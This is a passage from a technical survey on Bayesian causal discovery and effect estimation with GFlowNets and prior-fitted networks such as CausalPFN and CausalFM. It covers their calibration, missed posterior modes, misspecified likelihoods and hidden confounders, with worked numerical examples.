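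Both sides of the condition contain a stopping probability, so a network can also make them nearly equal by hardly ever stopping, whatever the rewards are. Samples from this degenerate near-solution would have as many arrows as possible. Deleu (2024) reports in the doctoral thesis *Generative Flow Networks* that this happened in practice. Computing $s(G')$ with an older copy of the network, updated only occasionally, prevented it.

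### One network for one dataset

DAG-GFlowNet's network takes graphs as input, not datasets. The data affect it only through the reward, which is computed from one fixed dataset. The network can generalize from partial graphs it has visited to ones it has not, so it amortizes over graphs, but not over datasets or simulated worlds. Each new dataset therefore requires retraining.

The reward and mask express explicitly the assumptions that a generator prior makes by simulation. $P(G)$ and the mask determine which graphs are possible, $P(D \mid G, \theta)$ specifies the form of the mechanisms and noise, and $P(\theta \mid G)$ determines which parameter values are plausible. Together they define a distribution over SCMs, which plays the role of the generator prior.

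The balance condition allows a developer to train one network for many datasets, by giving it the dataset as an extra input and training it on the rewards from many simulated datasets. Like the self-consistency loss of Mishra and colleagues, the condition requires no known true answer, so the training could include real datasets too. But if the network received a new dataset without further training, it would have to extrapolate, as AVICI and CSIvA do.

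### Sampling the mechanisms as well

The integral in the reward has a simple formula for only a few kinds of model. Deleu and colleagues used two of them, linear Gaussian mechanisms for continuous data and probability tables for categorical data. A sampled graph also doesn't give the size of a causal effect. Two extensions address both limitations by sampling mechanism parameters along with the graph.

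*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) presents JSP-GFN, which uses one GFlowNet for both. It builds a graph as before, and when it stops adding arrows it draws $\theta$ from a distribution that depends on the finished graph. The reward is $P(D \mid G,\theta)\,P(\theta \mid G)\,P(G)$, with no integral, so the mechanisms can be neural networks. The balance condition keeps its form, except that the probability of stopping and drawing particular parameters replaces the stopping probability:

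$$R(G',\theta')\,B(G \mid G')\,F(\theta \mid G) = R(G,\theta)\,F(G' \mid G)\,F(\theta' \mid G').$$

JSP-GFN usually draws $\theta$ from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. Deleu points out that this poorly suits neural-network mechanisms. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their weights, leaves its function unchanged, so the exact posterior has many separate peaks. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* suggests more flexible distributions, such as normalizing flows or diffusion models, as future work.

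VBG, from Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes*, splits the task between two distributions, $q(G)$ for graphs and $q(\theta \mid G)$ for parameters. It alternates between them, improving one while the other stays fixed. A GFlowNet represents $q(G)$, and its reward $\tilde R$ depends on the current $q(\theta \mid G)$:

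$$\log \tilde R(G) = \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta \mid G)}\big[w \log P(D \mid G,\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta \mid G)\,\|\,P(\theta \mid G)\big) + \log P(G).$$

The derivation gives $w = 1$, which makes this reward the same as DAG-GFlowNet's if $q(\theta \mid G)$ is the exact posterior over parameters. However, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues set $w = 0.1$ on all their datasets because they found that it helped stop the posterior from collapsing to a single point. With $w = 0.1$, each row of data counts as a tenth of a row when the sampler compares graphs. If two graphs differ by 10 in expected log-likelihood and are otherwise equal, the odds between them are about 22,000 to 1 with $w = 1$ but only 2.7 to 1 with $w = 0.1$. Because the developers' choice of $w$ widens the distribution, its width is not the uncertainty that Bayes' rule implies for the model.

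### Agreement with exact posteriors on small graphs

Five variables allow 29,281 DAGs, few enough to compute the reward of each one and obtain the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues did this for 20 datasets of 100 rows from random linear Gaussian worlds. The exact and sampled probabilities agreed closely for individual arrows, directed paths between variables, and membership in a variable's Markov boundary.

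Deleu later measured the distance between the two distributions over whole graphs and tested how much that distance depends on exploration. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69 when computed with natural logarithms. "Trajectory balance" is a related training rule that applies one condition to a whole sequence of additions.

| Training rule | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
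|---|---|---|---|
| Balance condition, with exploration | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, with exploration | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, without exploration | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |

Both rules were almost exact with exploration. Without it, the sampler trained only on graphs it had proposed, and its error grew quickly with the number of variables, probably because a network gets no training signal from a high-reward graph it never visits. Random choices can reach every important graph with five variables, but this is much less certain with 20.

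In a similar test with five variables, Deleu compared methods that sample both graphs and parameters. The next table shows how well their arrow probabilities matched the exact ones. BCD Nets and DiBS are variational methods that do not use GFlowNets.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Correlation with exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| VBG | 0.237 | 0.816 |
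| DiBS | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| MCMC (two versions) | 0.357 | 0.03 and 0.07 |

JSP-GFN's error was less than a tenth of any other method's, and it drew parameter values that were far more probable under the exact posterior. The MCMC figures are weak evidence about MCMC in general, because correlations this low suggest that the chains had not converged.

### Missed modes on larger graphs

With 20 variables there are about $10^{72}$ DAGs, so an exact comparison with the posterior is infeasible. Many studies instead report the expected SHD, the average number of errors in sampled graphs relative to the true one. Deleu objects that this is the wrong target for a Bayesian method. A sampler that always returned the true graph would have a perfect score of zero, but it would be a terrible approximation of a posterior that is spread over many graphs because the data are limited.

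He therefore also used a check that follows from Bayes' rule. If the sampler is accurate, then

$$\log P_{\text{sampler}}(G) \approx \log R(G) - \log P(D),$$

so a plot of the left side against $\log R(G)$ has a slope of 1. For 1,000 graphs sampled by DAG-GFlowNet, the slope was close to 1.

This check uses only graphs that the sampler has found. Suppose the posterior has two separate modes (groups of graphs), each with half the probability, and the sampler finds only one. If it gets the relative probabilities within that mode right, it gives every graph there twice its correct probability. All the points on the plot move up by $\ln 2$, but the slope is still 1. The analyst cannot detect the shift because $\log P(D)$ is unknown. Deleu acknowledges that the check is limited to the modes the sampler captures.

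DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with other methods on simulated data with 20 variables. With 50, it was still competitive but its results varied more, which Deleu and colleagues attribute partly to underfitting by the network. Reports on the two extensions, VBG and JSP-GFN, conflict. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues found that VBG did better than JSP-GFN on linear data with 20 and 50 variables. Deleu found that JSP-GFN predicted held-out data best with 20 variables, followed closely by VBG.

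Larger datasets make training harder because they concentrate the posterior on fewer graphs. Adding one arrow can then change the reward by an enormous factor, which the network has to reproduce. Scaling down the log rewards would make training easier, but the sampler would then learn a flatter distribution than the posterior.

An experiment with JSP-GFN on protein measurements is consistent with this. With 100 rows, the slope of log probability against log reward was close to the correct value of 1. With all 4,200 training rows it was 0.78, which means the sampler spread its probability too evenly over the models it found.

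### Protein data and the limits of the likelihood

In all the simulated tests above, the reward assumed the kind of mechanism that had produced the data. The Sachs protein dataset is a less controlled test, in which the likelihood is probably wrong. Deleu and colleagues used a linear Gaussian reward on 853 observational rows and compared the sampled graphs with the accepted graph, which has 17 arrows.

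They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Average number of arrows | Expected SHD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.25 | 22.88 | 0.541 |
| MC³ (MCMC) | 10.96 | 22.66 | 0.508 |
| Gadget (MCMC) | 10.59 | 21.77 | 0.479 |
| BCD Nets | 4.14 | 18.14 | 0.510 |

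An empty graph would have an SHD of 17, which is better than any of these methods achieved. Uncertainty about direction cannot explain results this poor, because a method that found exactly the right connections and assigned each direction a probability of 50% would have an AUROC of about 0.91.

Imperfect sampling is unlikely to be the main cause either, because the two MCMC methods used the same linear Gaussian score and also did about as well as chance. More probable causes are the likelihood, the small number of informative rows, and the known problems with this dataset: a disputed reference graph and possible hidden confounders and feedback.

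DAG-GFlowNet also had some sampling error. The best-scoring equivalence class of graphs it found had a lower score than the best one MC³ found, so it missed at least one high-scoring class.

A second experiment used 5,400 rows, including data from six interventions, with the measurements converted to categories. Earlier work computed the exact posterior probability of each arrow for these data and reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.700 for DAG-GFlowNet and 0.665 for MC³. If the earlier calculation used a comparable reward, the sampler accounts for the gap between 0.700 and 0.816. The remaining shortfall from 1 reflects the model, the data and the accepted graph. The reward was also calculated on the assumption that each intervention affected only its known target, although the molecules used may have affected several proteins.

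An explicit reward lets the analyst change the likelihood when it does not fit. In a dataset of 61 genes, many measurements were exactly zero because the gene was inactive, which a normal distribution cannot reproduce. Deleu gave JSP-GFN a likelihood that mixes exact zeros with a normal distribution whose mean comes from a neural network. On data from unseen interventions, JSP-GFN's negative log-likelihood was 265,100, compared with 1,073,000 for the better of two MCMC methods. JSP-GFN therefore predicted better than both, but this comparison does not measure how well the likelihood describes the genes.

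### A perfect sampler with the wrong reward

When researchers check a GFlowNet against an exact posterior, they compute both from the same reward. Any error in the likelihood affects both equally, so close agreement isn't evidence that the likelihood is right.

Suppose $A$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and $B = A^2$ plus a little noise. The two variables are strongly dependent, as a scatter plot would show, but their correlation is zero. A linear Gaussian likelihood uses only means, variances and correlations, so it doesn't capture this dependence. With more data, the exact posterior under this likelihood concentrates on the empty graph, and a GFlowNet that samples this posterior perfectly will almost always return that graph.

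The equal-variance assumption can cause an error that no plot reveals. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues assume that all the noise terms in a graph have the same variance. In his small-graph tests of JSP-GFN and VBG, Deleu fixed the noise variance in advance, and he notes that Markov-equivalent graphs then no longer have equal rewards. Suppose that in reality $A$ causes $B$:

$$A \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 4), \qquad B = 0.5A + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

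The following world has the opposite arrow but the same distribution, with variances of 4 and 2 and a covariance of 2:

$$B \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 2), \qquad A = B + \text{noise of variance } 2.$$

Only the second world has equal noise variances, so a reward based on that assumption favours $B \to A$. With 100 rows and the noise variance set to 2, the odds in favour of this wrong arrow typically exceed a million to one. Even a perfect sampler would therefore almost never return the true graph. It would predict that setting $A$ to 2 leaves the average of $B$ at zero, when it actually moves the average to 1.

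More observational data would strengthen the error, and held-out observational rows would fit the wrong model perfectly. Data from an intervention on $A$ would reveal it, so tests on unseen interventions, like those on the protein and gene data, are more informative than tests on held-out observational data. The linear Gaussian score in DAG-GFlowNet avoids this error because it gives Markov-equivalent graphs the same marginal likelihood. With a uniform prior over graphs, it would give each arrow a probability of 50%.

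Researchers could easily run a controlled test of a wrong likelihood with five variables. They could simulate data from nonlinear mechanisms and compute two exact posteriors, one with a linear reward and one with the correct reward. The distance between these posteriors would measure the error from the wrong likelihood, and the distance between the sampler's distribution and the linear-reward posterior would measure the sampler's own error.

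### Allowing for hidden confounders

DAG-GFlowNet and JSP-GFN both assume that the dataset includes every relevant variable. Suppose a hidden confounder produces the whole correlation of 0.8 between $A$ and $B$, and neither affects the other. The data rule out the empty graph, so a sampler restricted to DAGs over these two variables splits nearly all the probability between $A \to B$ and $B \to A$. If their rewards are equal, each gets almost 50%, and the correct answer, no arrow in either direction, gets almost no probability.

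Ancestral-graph GFlowNets are meant to remove this restriction by allowing more graphs. An ancestral graph can contain a two-headed arrow, $A \leftrightarrow B$, which means that neither variable causes the other but they share a hidden common cause. If the three graphs that connect $A$ and $B$ have equal rewards, a well-trained sampler draws each with probability one third. The true graph is now among the possible answers, but more observational data on these two variables would not make it more probable, because all three graphs can fit any correlation.

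An ordinary arrow also has a weaker meaning in an ancestral graph. $A \to B$ means that $A$ causes $B$, possibly through other variables, but the two may still share a hidden common cause. Even if the sampler assigned the arrow probability 1, the correlation between $A$ and $B$ would not determine the size of $A$'s effect on $B$.

### How the errors differ from those of simulation-trained networks

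A GFlowNet trained on the dataset being analyzed has to generalize across graphs but not to new datasets. Its own errors come from limited exploration and imperfect training. If it misses a mode of the posterior, it assigns too much probability to the graphs it did find.

These errors are easier to investigate than those of a simulation-trained network. An analyst can compute the reward for any graph, and so can score graphs found by other methods, run MCMC with the same reward, or train several samplers from different starting points and compare their results. More exploration and training can also reduce the errors, whereas a simulation-trained network gives the same answer unless it is updated. However, this approach requires a full training run for each dataset and a likelihood that the analyst can compute.

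## CausalPFN's credible intervals on function families absent from training

The tests of graph-predicting networks on unfamiliar data mostly measured accuracy and rarely checked confidence. Balazadeh and colleagues tested confidence more directly for treatment effects. They withheld families of functions from training and measured how often the credible intervals of their network, CausalPFN, contained the true effect.

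### Training worlds made from ordinary tables

CausalPFN's generator prior starts from tables of data, not from causal graphs. The program builds each training world in five steps.

1. It takes a table, either one of 337 real ones from the public repository OpenML or a synthetic one produced by a random neural network.
2. It picks some of the columns as covariates $X$.
3. It picks two other columns and relabels them $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the expected outcomes without and with treatment.
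4. It generates a random function $f$ of the covariates and treats each unit with a probability that rises with $f(X)$.
5. It keeps $\mu_1$ for treated units and $\mu_0$ for the rest, and usually adds noise to produce the observed outcome.

For example, a table of houses might supply floor area and age as covariates, price as the expected outcome without treatment, and distance to the nearest station as the expected outcome with treatment. These roles are meaningless for real houses, but they give the program both expected outcomes, and therefore the true effect, for every row. The treatment depends only on the covariates, so no world contains a hidden confounder and the effects are identifiable, as the consistency theorem requires. Other settings control how much the effect varies between units and how closely the covariates determine the treatment.

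In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out a side effect of the relabelling. The training target is the price in one row, which can differ from the average price of houses with the same floor area and age. Even with unlimited data, the best possible output is therefore a distribution as wide as the spread of prices among such houses. Its mean is correct, but its width overstates the uncertainty about the average price.

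### From 1,024 bins to an interval

The network is a transformer with 20 layers and about 20 million parameters. It divides the range of rescaled outcomes, from −10 to 10, into 1,024 bins and, for each query (covariates and a treatment), computes a score $\ell_j$ for every bin. The probability of bin $j$ is

$$q_j = \frac{\exp(\ell_j/\theta)}{\sum_{k=1}^{1024}\exp(\ell_k/\theta)},$$

where the temperature $\theta$ is normally 1. During training, the target is a narrow normal curve around the true expected outcome, because spreading the target over neighbouring bins makes training more stable.

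To get an interval for a conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the program draws 10,000 samples from the distribution for each treatment and takes the differences.

As a point estimator, CausalPFN did well on 310 benchmark datasets with known effects. Its average rank for CATE error was 2.30, against 3.57 for the next best method, the T-learner, which fits a separate outcome model to each treatment group. For the average treatment effect (ATE) it ranked 4.45, slightly behind the T-learner at 4.31. However, 200 of the 310 datasets are simulated versions of data from a single job-training study. On full marketing datasets with 64,000 to 2.5 million rows, CausalPFN had the lowest average score of five methods at ranking customers by how much they would respond.

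### Coverage on familiar and unfamiliar functions

For the calibration study, Balazadeh and colleagues trained separate networks on much narrower priors. In each world, the treatment function and both outcome functions came from one family, and the noise was normal, Laplace or uniform.

The sinusoidal worlds have 5 to 10 covariates and expected outcomes of the form

$$\mu_t(x) = w_t \cdot x + \sin(\omega\, w_t \cdot x),$$

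where $w_t$ is a list of random weights and $\omega$ is a frequency. The polynomial worlds have 10 to 20 covariates, each between −2 and 2. Their expected outcomes are weighted sums of the powers of each covariate up to some degree, with random weights between −5 and 5.

The tests on unfamiliar functions raised the frequency of the sinusoids or the degree of the polynomials. No network trained on one family was tested on the other.

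| Training worlds | Familiar tests | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ($\omega = 0$) | Linear | Frequencies up to 1, up to 2 and up to 3 |
| Frequencies up to 1 | Linear, up to 1 | Up to 2, up to 3 |
| Frequencies up to 2 | Linear, up to 1, up to 2 | Up to 3 |
| Quadratic | Quadratic | Cubic, quartic |
| Cubic | Quadratic, cubic | Quartic |

The credible intervals' coverage was at or above the nominal level on function families seen in training, but fell below it on families absent from training, where Balazadeh and colleagues call the networks severely overconfident. They plot coverage but give no figures for the shortfall.

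All the unfamiliar functions are more complex than the training functions, so the study does not test an unrelated family of similar complexity. The familiar category also includes functions that are very unlikely to appear in training. A quadratic function is formally a cubic one with zero cubic weights, but with 15 covariates, the chance that random weights between −5 and 5 all fall within 0.5 of zero is $10^{-15}$.

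### What an exact calculation would do

The overconfidence could come from the prior alone. Consider the network trained on quadratic worlds and a typical cubic world with 15 covariates. If the program uses the published formulas without rescaling the functions first, the best quadratic approximation misses the expected outcome by about 13.5 (root mean square). An exact Bayesian calculation under the quadratic prior attributes nothing to cubic terms. With 500 rows per treatment and noise of standard deviation 1, it would report a standard deviation of about

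$$\sqrt{31/500} \approx 0.25,$$

since a quadratic with 15 covariates has 31 weights, including a constant. The typical error is therefore about 54 times the stated one, and a 95% interval would contain the true value only about 3% of the time. This estimate ignores differences in covariates between the treated and untreated groups, but a more careful calculation would also find severe overconfidence.

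The trained network may be better or worse than this. The coverage curves measure the combined error of the prior and the network, as in most of the earlier experiments. The two errors would be unusually easy to separate here because the outcomes are linear in the unknown weights, so with normal noise an ordinary Bayesian regression gives the exact posterior. Running that regression on the same datasets would show how much of the undercoverage the network adds.

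This mismatch is also detectable without knowing the true effects. When the noise has standard deviation 1, outcomes that differ from their predictions by 13.5 are clear evidence that something is wrong.

### Rescaling the intervals with observed outcomes

Balazadeh and colleagues use this evidence to repair the intervals. They summarize miscalibration with the integrated coverage error (ICE). If $\mathrm{cov}(c)$ is the share of cases in which an interval with nominal level $c$ contains its target, then

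$$\mathrm{ICE} = \int_0^1 \big(\mathrm{cov}(c) - c\big)\,dc.$$

A calibrated network has an ICE of zero, and negative values indicate overconfidence. The minimum is −0.5, when the intervals never contain the target. For normally distributed errors that are $k$ times as large as the network predicts, ICE is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan k$, which is −0.20 for $k=2$ and −0.37 for $k=5$.

The main interest is in $\mathrm{ICE}_\tau$, the error for treatment effects, but computing it requires the true effects. A substitute, $\mathrm{ICE}_\mu$, can be computed from observed data by checking how often the interval for the expected outcome contains the observed outcome. Even an exact posterior would score below zero on $\mathrm{ICE}_\mu$, because observed outcomes include noise and the interval describes only their average.

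In every combination of network and test worlds, Balazadeh and colleagues found that $\mathrm{ICE}_\mu$ was less than or equal to $\mathrm{ICE}_\tau$. If this always holds, widening the intervals until $\mathrm{ICE}_\mu$ is zero leaves $\mathrm{ICE}_\tau$ at zero or above. Their repair applies this idea with five-fold calibration:

1. Split the observed rows into five parts.
2. Give the network four parts as data and query it about the units in the fifth, under the treatment each unit actually received.
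3. Repeat this for each part, and compare the intervals with the held-out outcomes to get $\mathrm{ICE}_\mu$.
4. Choose the temperature $\theta$ that brings $\mathrm{ICE}_\mu$ to zero.
5. Use the same temperature for both treatments when computing effect intervals.

A temperature $\theta$ above 1 flattens the histogram. If the histogram has the shape of a normal distribution, its variance grows by a factor of $\theta$, so tripling an interval's width requires a temperature of 9.

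After this step, CausalPFN's credible intervals were no longer overconfident on unfamiliar functions. They were calibrated or conservative on the sinusoidal networks and almost perfectly calibrated on the polynomial tests.

### When the rescaling is too wide, or not wide enough

The repair sets the width of the intervals from the differences between predicted and observed outcomes, which include ordinary noise as well as the network's error. Suppose the network's estimates of the expected outcomes have a typical error of 0.3, its stated error is 0.1, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The typical difference between predicted and observed outcomes is then $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.04$, so the repair widens the stated error to 1.04, about 3.5 times what it should be. The resulting intervals are conservative, but may be too wide to show whether a treatment works.

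The noise hardly matters in the cubic example, since $\sqrt{13.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 13.54$. The near-perfect calibration on polynomial worlds may therefore depend on their low noise. On noisy medical or economic data, the same repair could make the intervals much wider than necessary.

Rescaling also barely changes the estimates. Changing the temperature cannot move the histogram's peak, although it may slightly shift the mean if the histogram is skewed. In the cubic example, the rescaled intervals would be wide enough to reflect an error of 13.5, but the network would still be fitting a quadratic.

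The inequality between the two errors is an empirical pattern, not a theorem, and it can fail when some combinations of covariates and treatment are rare. Suppose that 99% of young patients take a drug and 99% of old patients do not. Suppose also that noise is negligible and that the network's intervals are calibrated for the common combinations but far from the truth for the rare ones. Only 1% of the observed outcomes come from rare combinations, so $\mathrm{ICE}_\mu$ is −0.005 and the repair changes almost nothing. But each patient's effect compares a common combination with a rare one, so the effect intervals miss the true effect for every patient and $\mathrm{ICE}_\tau$ is −0.5.

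The study gives some reason to think such failures are not routine. The inequality still held even though, under the published formulas, most units in the test worlds have a treatment probability below 1% or above 99%. However, the outcome functions in those worlds keep the same form across the range of covariates. A function that changes form where one treatment is rare would be a harder test.

Even when the inequality holds, a non-negative ICE does not guarantee that the 95% intervals have 95% coverage. The integral averages over all nominal levels, so overcoverage at low levels can offset undercoverage at high ones. For example, a network's intervals might always contain the true effect for 80% of units and always miss it for the other 20%. Coverage is then 80% at every level, so the ICE is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, which looks conservative even though the 95% intervals miss the true effect for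 one unit in five. Temperature scaling can produce this pattern because it applies one temperature to every unit. Units whose functions and covariates resemble the training data may get intervals that are too wide, while intervals for units unlike the training data are still too narrow.

Finally, the repair works only if the mismatch shows up in observed outcomes. With a hidden confounder, predictions of those outcomes can be perfectly calibrated even though the effect estimates are wrong.

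### The released network

Balazadeh and colleagues trained the released CausalPFN on the full collection of real and synthetic tables. Unlike the narrow networks, it produced generally conservative intervals on both the sinusoidal and the polynomial worlds, and strongly conservative ones on two standard benchmarks, IHDP and ACIC 2016. This is encouraging for broad priors, but it isn't a test on a withheld class, because nobody removed functions resembling the test functions from the training tables.

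Balazadeh and colleagues suggest that the intervals may be conservative because the training target is smoothed. The relabelled columns could also contribute. In the house example, the training target varies among houses with identical covariates, so the network learns to output some spread even when the average is certain.

For a conservative network, the repair narrows the intervals by lowering the temperature. This brought coverage closer to the nominal level on all the datasets tested and made it nearly ideal on the job-training benchmarks. But those benchmarks suit the method because, as Stith and colleagues explain, the simulated outcomes depend only on measured covariates, so there is no hidden confounding. On data with a hidden confounder, narrowing the intervals would make a wrong effect estimate look more certain.

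It is also hard to judge in advance whether a real dataset lies within CausalPFN's prior. Stith and colleagues write that no one has published research on the quality of priors for causal networks of this kind, although researchers have begun to compare priors for networks that do ordinary prediction.

### Intervals for individual and average effects

CausalPFN returns a separate distribution for each query, without the correlation between their errors. This can make effect intervals too wide or too narrow, even inside the training prior. For example, if each of the two expected outcomes has a posterior standard deviation of 1, sampling them separately gives the effect a variance of 2. If their posterior correlation is 0.5, the correct variance is 1, and a nominal 95% interval has coverage of about 99%. If the correlation is −0.5, the correct variance is 3, and coverage falls to about 89%.

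Danisman and colleagues study a related problem for individual effects, the difference between one unit's outcomes with and without treatment. In their example, both outcomes share the same noise, with variance 1, and the model's uncertainty about each expected outcome is independent, also with variance 1. The noise cancels in the difference, so the correct variance is 2. A network that predicts the two noisy outcomes separately gives each a variance of 2. Treating these predictions as independent gives an effect variance of 4. Knowing that the noise has a correlation of 1 does not fix the problem, because applying that correlation to the predictions gives an effect variance of 0. CausalPFN predicts expected outcomes without noise and would get this case right, but its intervals are too narrow for individual effects when the noise differs between the two treatments.

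They solve this by training the network on both outcomes of each simulated unit, so that it learns a joint distribution. They applied this to three causal networks, including a version of CausalPFN retrained without its first training stage. They replaced CausalPFN's 1,024 bins with a 32-by-32 grid to keep the output at a similar size.

The 95% intervals for individual effects were evaluated with the interval score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty proportional to how far the true effect falls outside it. On random causal systems with nonlinear mechanisms, joint training improved every network's score, by 18% to 78%. On six causal scenarios, the original CausalPFN scored better than the jointly trained version, but when both used the same coarse resolution, the jointly trained version scored better by 6% to 44%. These results cannot show how an unfamiliar function family affects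 coverage, because the score does not separate coverage from width and the test worlds differ from CausalPFN's training worlds in several ways at once.

For the ATE, the dependence between units matters even more. Balazadeh and colleagues propose intervals based on samples from the units' separate distributions, whereas Danisman and colleagues say that no existing causal network of this type reports a distribution for the ATE. They disagree partly about what such samples represent. If each of 1,000 units has an effect with posterior standard deviation 1, sampling the effects independently gives their average a standard deviation of about 0.03. If all the units share the same error, as they might when the network has inferred the wrong function family, the correct standard deviation is 1.

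Danisman and colleagues average the quantiles of the individual distributions, which assumes that all the errors rise and fall together, and then multiply the interval's width by a correction factor. Joint training combined with this rescaling gave significantly better ATE interval scores in 42 of 48 comparisons across networks and benchmarks. But they fit the correction factor on worlds drawn from each network's own prior, so it is not guaranteed to work when the real functions come from a family outside that prior.

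## Hidden confounders: leaving them out of the prior or putting them in

A hidden confounder can make an effect estimate badly wrong without leaving any error in the observed outcomes. Suppose a treatment $T$ and a hidden cause $U$ each have mean zero and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.6. All variables are normal, and the outcome is

$$Y = 0.2\,T + 0.5\,U + \text{noise of variance } 0.84.$$

One more unit of treatment raises the average outcome by 0.2. But rows with a high treatment also tend to have a high $U$, which averages $0.6t$ among rows where $T=t$. The average outcome in those rows is $0.2t + 0.5 \times 0.6t = 0.5t$, so the observed slope is 0.5.

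An analyst who never measured $U$ cannot tell this world from an unconfounded twin in which the effect really is 0.5.

| | Confounded world | Unconfounded twin |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome among rows with $T=t$ | $0.5t$ | $0.5t$ |
| Variance of the outcome in those rows | 1 | 1 |
| Average outcome after setting $T$ to $t$ | $0.2t$ | $0.5t$ |
| Variance of the outcome after setting $T$ | 1.09 | 1 |

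If the generator prior contains no hidden confounders, the exact posterior for the effect concentrates around the observed slope. With 10,000 rows, the slope has a standard error of 0.01, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.52. The true effect of 0.2 is 30 standard errors below the centre of that interval, and more data would narrow the interval without moving it toward the true effect.

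Every check on observed outcomes passes. Predictions for held-out rows are right on average, and their 95% intervals cover 95% of the outcomes. Temperature scaling uses the same outcomes, so it would not help.

A developer could instead give each of the two worlds a prior probability of one half. Any given dataset is equally likely in both worlds, so the posterior stays at 50:50 however many rows there are. The posterior mean is 0.35, which is wrong in both worlds, but any 95% interval includes both 0.2 and 0.5. Developers of causal networks disagree about whether this is better than the narrow interval.

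### The case for excluding non-identifiable worlds

Balazadeh and colleagues leave hidden confounders out of CausalPFN's prior because their consistency theorem, Proposition 1, requires identifiable effects. In the example, removing the confounded world from the prior makes the posterior mean converge to 0.5, which is correct in the remaining world.

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, extend the argument to other causal problems. Their framework, CausalFM, starts from a set of assumptions under which a formula gives the effect from the observed distribution. In the example, if there are no hidden confounders, that formula is the slope. They call a prior well specified if the effect computed from the posterior converges to the true effect in every world that satisfies the assumptions.

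The paper's Theorem 4.3 states that a well-specified prior must give zero probability to worlds whose data look compatible with the assumptions but whose effect differs from the value the formula gives.

1. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the worlds that share the true observed distribution $P$.
2. Those worlds all give the data the same probability, so they keep their prior proportions.
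3. The posterior mean therefore tends to the prior-weighted average of their effects,

$$\frac{1}{\Pi(\mathcal{E}(P))}\int_{\mathcal{E}(P)} Q(S)\,\Pi(dS),$$

where $\mathcal{E}(P)$ is the set of worlds $S$ with observed distribution $P$, $Q(S)$ is the effect in world $S$, and $\Pi$ is the prior. In the 50:50 example this average is 0.35, so the estimate is wrong even if the real world is the unconfounded one.

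The theorem assumes that the errors do not cancel. They can cancel if the prior also contains a world with an effect of 0.8 and a hidden cause that lowers the outcome. With equal probabilities on effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the estimate is consistent for the unconfounded world, although the posterior never narrows. The proof also assumes that a single observed distribution has positive prior probability, which is not normally true of continuous priors, but the same reasoning should work with conditional probabilities.

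Neither theorem applies when the real world violates the assumptions. They show what an analyst loses by including confounded worlds in the prior when there is no hidden confounding. If there is hidden confounding, excluding it from the prior leads to the interval from 0.48 to 0.52, which including it may avoid.

Ma and colleagues also argue that a prior with arbitrarily strong confounding makes inference uninformative. Without a limit on the strength of confounding, every effect is compatible with the data in the example. Even an effect of −3 fits if a hidden cause has a correlation of 0.96 with the treatment and raises the outcome enough. A developer could allow only weak confounding, but Ma and colleagues reply that this is also an assumption, which may be false and which users need to know about. The same is true of excluding hidden confounding, which sets the limit to zero.

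### Hidden confounders that other variables can correct for

A prior restricted to identifiable worlds can still contain hidden confounders if other measured variables make the treatment effect identifiable. One example is an instrumental variable, which changes the treatment, shares no hidden cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose a clinic sends reminders at random, and a reminder raises $T$ by 0.5 on average. If the true effect of $T$ is 0.2, a reminder raises the outcome by $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ on average. Dividing 0.1 by 0.5 recovers the effect without measuring the confounder $U$.

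Another such case is the front-door setting, in which the treatment affects the outcome only through a measured mediator that the hidden confounder does not influence directly. Ma and colleagues trained separate models for the front-door setting, for instrumental variables, and for data without hidden confounding, and the user chooses the one whose assumptions fit the problem. Do-PFN is a single network for many causal structures, and the user does not specify which one applies.

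The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated conditional average treatment effects (CATEs), averaged over simulated datasets.

| Test worlds | CausalFM | Do-PFN | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounding | 0.515 | 0.586 | 0.563 |
| Instrument with two values | 0.422 | 0.523 | 0.427 |
| Continuous instrument | 0.579 | 0.675 | 0.516 |
| Front-door | 0.847 | 1.274 | 0.889 |

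CausalFM beat Do-PFN in every row, but most of the gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, which range from about 0.13 to 0.38. The test datasets also seem to come from the same kinds of simulator as CausalFM's training data. On ACIC 2016, a benchmark built from real covariates, CausalFM's error was 0.638, compared with 0.857 for Do-PFN and 0.239 for CausalPFN. These figures measure accuracy, not whether any method's intervals were wide enough.

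Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when the user picks the wrong model. On data with an instrument and a hidden confounder, the error was 0.422 for the correct model and 0.489 for one trained on worlds without hidden confounding. On front-door data, the two errors were 0.847 and 0.876. These increases of 16% and 3% suggest something other than confounding caused most of the error in these tests. The increases could be larger on large datasets, where the correct model's error should keep falling while the confounding bias remains.

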